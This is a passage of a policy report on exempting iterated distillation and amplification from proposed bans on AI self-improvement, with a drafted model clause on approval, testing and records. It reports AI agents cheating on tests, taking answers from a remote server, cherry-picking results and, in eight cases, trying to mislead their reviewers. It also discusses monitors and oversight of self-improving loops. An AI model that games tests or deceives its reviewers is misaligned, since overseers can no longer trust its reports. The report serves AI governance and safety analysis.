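| Proposal | What it tests | Would IDA need an exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Mechanism: whether one trained system plays a major role in improving another | Yes, from the second round, on the broad reading |
| ControlAI's UK draft bill | Mechanism and human approval, with a separate ban based on capability | Probably not for a human-run loop, possibly for a human-modelled one, and yes for an AI-run loop without advance approval |
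| Beijing red line | Human approval and assistance | Yes for an AI-run loop, and possibly for a human-modelled one |
| MIRI's treaty drafts | Compute, with extra limits on research | Yes for large projects |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capability | Yes, once a model reaches a forbidden level |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Reporting | No, because it forbids nothing |

An exemption matters most under *A Narrow Path*, which, read broadly, would stop even a small human-run loop. MIRI's drafts already include a way to grant exemptions, but the UK draft has none for research.

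### Whether to allow one at all

The practical objection to an exemption is that any developer could claim a safety purpose. An IDA project and a race to build the most capable model can use the same staff, chips and code, and inspectors cannot see motives. Deep Cogito already describes a single training method as both an alignment strategy and a step towards self-improving AI. ControlAI's draft blocks such claims because good intentions are no defence to its main offence. If an exempted project went badly wrong, the harm might also be permanent, whereas refusing the exemption might only delay useful research.

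Others think AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until people make radical progress on alignment, and that people will have to enhance their own abilities to make that progress. This would take a long time, so the world would probably need a long pause. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, attributes roughly this view to MIRI's leadership. If it is right, an overseer in IDA would come to depend on her helpers before she had good reason to trust them.

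Carlsmith himself disagrees. He describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up capabilities research. In the other, AI that people can already use safely speeds up safety work, which lets them safely use more capable AI. If only the first loop gets AI help, he expects capabilities to outrun safety unless developers hold back a great deal. He wants developers to spend as long as possible in a "sweet spot", where AI can transform safety work but cannot yet overpower humanity.

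This argument is strongest against a ban that some developers would ignore, because such a ban would take AI help away only from those who obeyed it. Frontier models already contribute to the development of their successors, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes. But if a ban did stop AI from speeding up capabilities research, safety researchers would have less to keep up with and could more easily work without AI. Carlsmith also accepts that people invite scepticism when they race towards danger while promising to stop at the last second.

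In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Meta researchers Weston and Foerster argue that people and AI systems should do AI research together at every stage, from choosing problems to analysing errors. They expect this "co-improvement" to be both faster and safer than AI that improves itself alone. A human-run loop fits the idea well. But they don't test co-improvement in the paper, and their goal is a form of superintelligence, which most of the bans exist to prevent.

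OpenAI prefers to limit results. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed people, and would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Its preferred measure, alongside other tests, is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

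Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Under a limit on results, regulators would not have to decide what counts as a major role or a material stage. Developers could use any method, including IDA, as long as the model stayed within the limit. The weakness is that developers must build a model before anyone can measure it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in rules that leave its research methods alone, although it wants them to be binding. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said the company would work with Congress on mandatory regulation based on capability.

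OpenAI does make one exception based on mechanism, which would rule out some AI-run loops regardless of the models' capabilities. In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and should wait until there is a safe way to do it.

### Why a safety purpose is not enough

A test based on purpose would exempt too much even if every developer were honest. Weston and Foerster argue that many current harms happen because models are not capable enough. For example, a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) works because the model does not understand what is going on. By that reasoning, a developer could sincerely describe almost any increase in capability as safety work.

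A loop can also go wrong without anyone intending it. In describing a research agenda called "Supervising AIs Improving AIs", Quintin Pope gives the example of a model that removes implausible texts from its successor's training data. If the model is slightly prejudiced against a group of people, it will rate favourable texts about them as less plausible and remove more of them. The successor, trained on what is left, becomes more prejudiced and filters the next set of data more harshly.

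An exemption therefore needs conditions that an inspector can check without knowing what the developer hopes to achieve.

### Human approval before each round

Before each round, a person should approve the tasks, the training method and the source of the training signal. This prevents AI systems from making those choices alone, and it gives that person a regular chance to stop the training. An inspector could compare the date of the approval with the computer cluster's record of when training began.

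The approval should cover one exact version of the training code. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used this rule in a study where Anthropic's model Claude designed training methods for other models. Any edit to the code cancelled its approval, and the scoring program rejected unapproved work. Another copy of Claude gave the approvals, but a person could do the same job.

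A compulsory wait after each round would help, because a signature means little if the signer has no time to study what the round produced. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended 60 to 90 days. Over ten rounds of IDA, waiting 14 days after each round would add 20 weeks, and waiting 90 days would add almost two and a half years.

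### Evidence that the teacher still outperforms the student

After each round, the developer should show that the amplified system still outperforms the student. This lead is neither strictly necessary for safety nor enough to ensure it, but losing it is a good reason to stop and investigate.

An inspector could give both systems new questions with known answers. To be about 95% confident that an observed lead is not due to chance, the inspector needs roughly this many questions:

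n = (1.96/d)² × [a(1 − a) + s(1 − s)]

Here a is the share of questions that the amplified system gets right, s is the student's share, and d is the difference between them. If the scores are 90% and 85%, the inspector needs about 335 questions to show that the amplified system is still better. If better distillation raises the student's score to 88%, the number rises to about 1,880. Somewhat fewer are needed if both systems tend to get the same questions wrong. If the overseer spends half an hour on each question, the first test takes her about 170 hours and the second takes 940.

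A student can also score well on average while misleading its overseer in one narrow area. The inspector should therefore plant faults in some of the student's answers and count how many the amplified system finds. This still tests only the kinds of fault the inspector thought of.

In a human-modelled loop, the overseer should also redo a random sample of the decisions that the predictor made for her. If she agrees with all 300 decisions in a sample, she can be about 95% confident that she would disagree with fewer than 1% of the rest. With four million training answers, as in OpenAI's puzzle trial, 1% would still be 40,000 answers.

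### A limit on rounds or total capability

As the case of AlphaGo Zero suggests, an exemption also needs a limit on the whole sequence of training rounds. A limit on the number of rounds would be easy to check, but a limit on capability relative to the starting model would be harder to evade. The developer would keep a copy of the starting model, and the inspector would run the same tests on it and the newest student.

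Perplexity may be a poor measure for this purpose. IDA trains models to answer questions, and a student could get much better at that without getting better at predicting ordinary text. The tests should therefore cover the tasks the loop trains on and dangerous skills it might improve by accident.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that recursive self-improvement is a significant security risk, but no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. Without an agreed limit, any number written into an exemption would be a political choice about how much risk to accept.

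### Safety tests and a duty to stop

Each student should pass safety tests before it helps to train the next. The tests must examine the student itself, not just its training data, because the experiments on subliminal learning found that harmless-looking data can pass on a teacher's traits. They should also compare the student with the starting model, since small losses can accumulate if each student only has to match the one before.

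Chen and colleagues rejected a training method if the trained model scored clearly below the original on general ability, after allowing for chance. On a 300-question test, a model that started at 60% could lose about five percentage points and still pass. That margin is reasonable for a single step, but over ten steps the losses could add up to 50 points. A safety test with the same margin would have the same weakness.

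Pope also worries that a model's words could stop meaning what they used to after several rounds of training on AI-made data. This would be especially bad for IDA, because the overseer relies on reading her helpers' answers. Developers could check for this by having the student write a program and describe what it does, then running the program to see whether the description is accurate.

The inspector should keep the tests away from the developer's computers. Anthropic reports that Claude has cheated in research by taking test answers from a remote server and by picking out its most favourable results.

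If a student fails, training should stop. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported a recent example of such a pause. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and held back its largest planned run while smaller ones provided more evidence of alignment. OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. An exemption should give that decision to a regulator, because a company losing valuable training time has a strong reason to explain a failure away.

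### Records

For each round, the developer should keep the approval, the code, the test results, the student's parameters and the training answers, with a note of who or what produced each answer. An inspector could use these records to tell a human-run loop from a human-modelled one, and to trace a fault back to the round where it began. Storing them need not be expensive, since a student with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

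The main risk is that someone changes the records later. Chen and colleagues had each AI researcher write a short paper describing its method before training, and locked the text before anyone saw the results. A regulator could get the same protection with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone edits the file. If the developer sends the regulator a hash of its plan before each round, an inspector can later confirm that the plan hasn't been changed. A hash cannot prove that the plan was honest, so inspectors would still have to compare the plan with the code and the training data.

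### A model clause

The following clause is this report's own draft and is not part of any of the proposals. The values in square brackets are placeholders.

> 1. A developer may use AI systems to produce training signals for another AI system, or to choose how to train it, only if the developer meets all the conditions below.
> 2. Before each round, a named person who has studied the results of the previous round must approve the tasks, the training method and the source of the training signals in writing.
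> 3. After each round, the teacher must outperform the student on the regulator's tests and find at least [95]% of the faults that the regulator plants in the student's work. If a model stands in for a person, that person must also check a random sample of its decisions.
> 4. No student may score more than [X] points above the starting model on the regulator's capability tests, however many rounds the developer runs.
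> 5. Each student must pass the regulator's safety tests before anyone puts it to use, including to help train another model. If it fails, the developer must stop the loop until the regulator agrees that it may continue.
> 6. The developer must keep the approvals, code, training signals, models and test results for [ten] years, and let the regulator inspect them.
> 7. A round ends when a newly trained model replaces a helper. "Teacher" means everyone and everything that produces the training signals. A safety purpose does not excuse a breach.

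### Where the clause goes wrong

| Case | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-run loop | Legal if the students pass their tests | Whether the overseer can still find faults |
| Human-modelled loop | Legal if training happens in separate rounds | Whether the predictor's decisions match the person's |
| AI-run loop | Illegal unless a person approves the AI's choices before every round | Approval |
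| AlphaGo Zero | Illegal | Approval and the limit on capability |
| Training on AI feedback | Often unclear | Whether the AI judge outperforms the student |
| Anthropic's automated researchers | Illegal | Approval and, in one experiment, the comparison with the teacher |

The clause allows too much when approval becomes a formality. In an AI-run loop, an engineer could read each of the AI's proposals, fail to think of an objection, and sign. The Beijing red line is stricter because it also requires human assistance. The clause might also allow Deep Cogito's method, because its definition of a teacher does not require a person. Requiring the training signal to come from a person, or from a model that imitates one, would exclude that method, but also many ordinary uses of AI feedback.

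The clause also forbids some harmless research. The helper in OpenAI's puzzle trial changed continually, so nobody could have approved every new round. AlphaGo Zero's search outperformed its network, as the clause requires, but nobody approved each replacement of the best player. The program also started from random moves and improved so much that it would break almost any limit on capability, yet a program that only plays Go poses little danger. An exception for small or single-purpose models would allow both projects, but a regulator would then have to make sure developers did not use many small models together to do what the clause forbids.

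AI feedback raises a larger problem because it is so common. In Constitutional AI, for example, a language model criticises and rewrites answers to follow a list of written principles. Weston and Foerster class this as a form of self-improvement, and say that AI judges and AI-made training data are now standard in building frontier models. People can easily approve the principles and the method in advance, but it is harder to show that the judge outperforms the student, since the two may start as the same model. A judge given the principles and time to think might still find faults in the student's quick answers, much as an amplified system does.

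Because the practice is so widespread, nearly every frontier developer would need to meet the clause's conditions. The clause would then work more like a licensing system for the whole industry than an exemption for a safety method. Supporters of a ban might welcome that, but such a system would need a much larger regulator.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

The clause fits the study by Chen and colleagues worst, because that study nearly reverses IDA's division of work. In IDA, people choose the method and the helpers supply training answers, whereas in the study Claude chose the methods and the researchers barred it from training models on its own answers or those of a larger model.

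The aim was to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. Teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time:

1. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results.
2. It proposed a training method and described it in a short paper.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude, checked the code against the rules.
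4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the model, and the agent used the score to choose its next attempt.

People chose the failures and the tests. In 74% of the methods, the training data drew on the small model's own answers. For all ten failures, the leading method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

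On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while methods from human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours Claude because its score in each run was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the human researchers could not revise their proposals.

The study would fail under the model clause because no person approved each method. Spending half an hour on each of the 1,601 methods would take a reviewer about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, which would remove much of the benefit of automation. But Chen and colleagues found cheating or attempted cheating in 39 cases, including eight in which an agent tried to mislead its reviewer. None of the eight reached the top three for its failure, but the researchers warn that an agent more intent on high scores could do worse.

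A better rule might let a person approve a limited search in advance, with a fixed computing budget and fixed tests, and then examine only the winning methods. This would be much safer if none of the trained models helped train another. The main experiments met that condition, because Claude did the research and the small models were only its subjects.

Another experiment is harder for an exemption to accommodate. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early Opus is slightly more capable, scoring 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of many abilities, to Sonnet's 156. Sonnet could write training data but not new methods. Within about 60 hours, it had raised the early model's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

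The clause would forbid this experiment if the regulator's tests also ranked Sonnet below the early Opus. That may be too strict, because the audit decided which training data worked, so the result did not depend on Sonnet's ability to judge a stronger model. But the audit measures only some kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive training on other tasks. They also say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, the kind of work IDA is for.

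### How OpenAI's safety cases compare

Instead of setting some fixed conditions, a regulator could require the developer to make a safety case for its project. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to development as well as deployment, and counts training and fine-tuning as development.

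OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company now reviews its models before they move from research to employee use, and again before public release.

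| Condition in the model clause | OpenAI's nearest equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each round | Documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues | Distillation by imitation is not reinforcement learning |
| Teacher outperforms student | Tests of how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour | OpenAI tests whether a model is easy to monitor, not which system is more capable |
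| Limit on capability | Its November proposal for limits relative to people | The proposal depends on shared standards |
| Safety tests and a duty to stop | A safety review before each stage, and pauses in training | OpenAI decides whether to continue |
| Records open to a regulator | Written, evidence-based safety documentation | OpenAI's own safety bodies oversee the reviews |

The difference over imitation could matter a great deal, because a developer could run many rounds of imitative IDA without starting a reinforcement learning run, even if every student was more capable than the last. The stages leave a similar gap, since all ten rounds of an IDA project could take place in the research stage. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, a safeguard at that stage that the model clause lacks.

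OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator thezvi was unsure the plan would be enough but thought carrying it out in full would be a huge improvement on current practice.

A safety case could improve the weakest part of the model clause, the requirement that the teacher outperform the student. If the student was more capable, the developer could argue that the overseer could still check its work, as she can when a model factors a large number. The regulator would then have to judge that argument instead of reading a test score. For the hard tasks that IDA was designed for, the developer would have to show that amplification and distillation both preserve alignment, which nobody can do yet. Until someone can, an exemption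 based on safety cases would mostly help projects with small models or with answers that people can check in some other way.
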